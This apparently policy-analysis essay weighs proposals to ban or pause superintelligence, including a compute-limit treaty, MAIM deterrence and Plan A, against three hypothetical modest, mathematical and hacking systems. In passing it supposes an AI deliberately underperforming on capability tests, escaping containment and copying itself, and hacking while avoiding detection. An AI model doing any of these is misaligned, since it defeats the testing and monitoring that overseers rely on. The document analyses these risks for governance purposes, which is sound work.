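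A modestly superhuman system might be the hardest to recognise, because no single result would stand out and its developers might think they had just made a slightly better model. Broad tests could reveal its lead within weeks, unless it deliberately did badly on them. But people would also have the most ways to contain it, because other AIs would be nearly as good. Plan A relies on this kind of control for systems at the level of top human geniuses. Models from rival companies and countries would monitor everything the systems did and report suspicious behaviour to people, while human experts and other AIs kept testing the defences. Astral Codex Ten says these measures would not contain a true superintelligence. A modest one might be close to the limit of what they could contain, and if it escaped and made many copies of itself, its small lead could quickly become a serious problem.

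People would learn about the mathematical system almost immediately, because its proofs would be spectacular and a computer could check them. They could limit it to reading questions and writing proofs. Since it would be worse than the best people at planning and persuasion, it would be unlikely to seize power by itself. Its results could still be dangerous, since one might expose a weakness in a widely used cipher and another might make AI much cheaper to train. Even people who knew exactly how good the system was could overlook what somebody could do with a particular proof.

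The hacking system could leave people the least time to respond. Its developers might discover its ability in tests, but outsiders might learn of it only from the damage, since a good intruder avoids detection. Poor planning could expose the system early but would not necessarily make it harmless. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did real damage even though they misunderstood their situation. People could disconnect networks, repair software and restore data from backups, though recovery would become more expensive with every day of delay. They would probably win in the end, because the system would still depend on electricity and machines that people maintained. Of the three systems, this one seems the most likely to gain a major but not decisive advantage.

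The mathematical and hacking systems have the same average score, 14.4, and the same lowest score, 8. A rule based on either number would treat them the same, although one is much more dangerous. Other simple rules fail in different ways.

| A ban applies if... | Modest system | Mathematical system | Hacking system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every score is above 10 | Yes | No | No |
| The average is above 13 | No | Yes | Yes |
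| Any score is above 20 | No | Yes | Yes |
| The hacking score is above 10 | Yes | No | Yes |

The last rule is the most sensible of the four because it concerns an ability that can directly cause harm. But regulators would need a similar rule and a reliable test for every dangerous skill, including those nobody had thought of. They would also have to repeat the tests after release, because a better harness, like the one that helped GPT-6 Astra, could give a model a banned ability without new training.

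### What the main proposals assume

The best-known call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organised the statement, argues in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that AI tools could help solve major problems without a race to superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from both the left and the right. A comment on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a poll in which 64 percent of people opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe, while 5 percent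 supported fast, unregulated development.

The statement describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. None of the three invented systems clearly qualifies. The modest one might not be far enough ahead, and the other two are worse than the best people in four fields out of five. A ban on systems that meet this definition would be enough only if no earlier system were seriously dangerous. But the signatories want to prohibit "development", which could include years of earlier work. Their statement does not define when development begins, so lawmakers would have to choose an earlier line.

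The draft treaty sets a numerical limit on training. The limit of 10²⁴ operations is slightly below what DeepSeek used to train a leading model, DeepSeek-V3. People could keep using existing models but could not modify them with more than 10²³ operations of further training. The drafters would prefer to limit abilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A numerical limit also avoids disputes about the meaning of words like "superhuman". Arms treaties have used such limits before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

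Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger. If better algorithms keep making training three times as efficient each year, after three years a run at the limit would produce a model that originally required 27 times as much computation. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, delivered roughly two years' worth of improvement at once. The treaty would therefore also restrict research on more capable general AI.

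The treaty makes some allowance for uneven systems. Officials could permit larger training runs for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, and could pause an approved run if the model developed worrying abilities. The plan doesn't require anyone to know whether the first superintelligence would be modest, jagged or overwhelmingly strong. But it assumes that a dangerous system would need a lot of computing power, which may be less true of a system that specializes in hacking than of one that is good at everything. The plan would also be much harder to justify if people could easily stop the first superintelligent systems.

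Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that governments would keep to a moratorium triggered by tests for dangerous abilities, because armies want those abilities and each country would suspect the others of cheating. They propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A country that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, through anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.

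Deterrence works only if countries believe that early superintelligence would bring an enormous advantage, since otherwise they wouldn't risk a war to prevent it. They also have to see it coming while sabotage can still work. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz doubts that these conditions would hold. Rivals might not notice the project or understand its importance, or might refuse to risk so much on a mere probability. He points out that North Korea built nuclear weapons after correctly betting that nobody would do enough to stop it, and that superintelligence is a much less definite threshold than a bomb. He also questions whether delaying a project by a few months would achieve much.

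These problems would be worse if the first system were only modestly or unevenly superhuman. If each new model were only slightly better than the last, rivals might not think any single step was worth a war, even if the steps soon added up to a decisive lead. If systems were uneven, rivals might attack a project because its system had produced a famous proof, and ignore one whose system had quietly become very good at hacking.

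Proposals based on resilience suit a small lead better. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends resilience and mutual restraint and reassurance instead of threats to attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that countries are in a dangerous race because they expect the first one with AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Resilience is valuable if a country can survive being behind for a while, but it would do little against a system that could take complete control.

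### The case for a late line and for an early one

A ban that begins too early gives up benefits to prevent a danger that might be years away. The treaty's drafters accept that it would cost industry money, give up America's lead in AI and create powers that governments could abuse. People who think early systems would be weak or easy to contain have good reason to prefer a later line, which would let researchers study systems close to the dangerous level instead of guessing what they would be like.

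Plan A makes the most detailed case for drawing the line late. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to supervise their AI chips jointly. They then let AI improve under a shared limit on its abilities, and pause in the mid-2030s, when it matches top human geniuses. Huge numbers of these systems work on alignment, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan's creators don't think people can prevent superintelligence, only slow it down until the world is ready.

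They also see risks in stopping for too long. Treaties fail: New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. A secret project using chips that inspectors missed might reach an intelligence explosion in somewhat more than a decade. Ordinary progress in chips and algorithms would eventually let much smaller computers train dangerous models.

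The plan's main weakness is that people would have to recognise the level at which to pause, and systems with uneven abilities may never be at one level. By the time a system's weakest abilities reached the level of a genius, it might be able to hack its way out of any data centre. Setting a limit for each dangerous ability would help, but it might require a pause long before the systems were good enough at alignment research to make the pause useful.

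Even Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's creators, doubts that people will solve the alignment problem in time, according to the interview summary *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If they didn't, the plan would allow the pause to continue indefinitely.

A company that paused on its own would have little time before rivals caught up. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic is in effect racing to build the most capable AI it can control, and would then pause and use its lead to work on alignment. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. A longer pause would require rivals to stop too.

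The case for an early line is that drawing it too late is hard to undo. Developers can later restart a safe training run that they stopped, but if they finish one that produces a dangerous system, governments have to control everyone who runs the model as well as everyone who trains new ones. Each year a ban is delayed also puts more chips into use and gives governments more reason to build secret data centres. The treaty is meant to stop progress before AI can automate AI research, and because AI is doing a growing share of the work at Anthropic, the margin for doing so is smaller than when the treaty was written.

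A RAND strategy paper, described in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), treats the nearness of danger as one of five main uncertainties. Plans that buy time and strengthen defences make more sense if danger is close, while the case for faster development is stronger if it is distant. RAND recommends that the United States spend money now to keep both options open.

To keep the option of drawing the line late, governments would have to prepare early. The technology for monitoring data centres under Plan A would take one or two years to prepare, and the draft treaty allows another 120 days to gather the chips. If AI were improving at twice its earlier pace, it would make as much progress in those 120 days as it used to make in about eight months. A government that waited for a superintelligent system before starting this work might therefore have to enforce the ban against a much stronger system.
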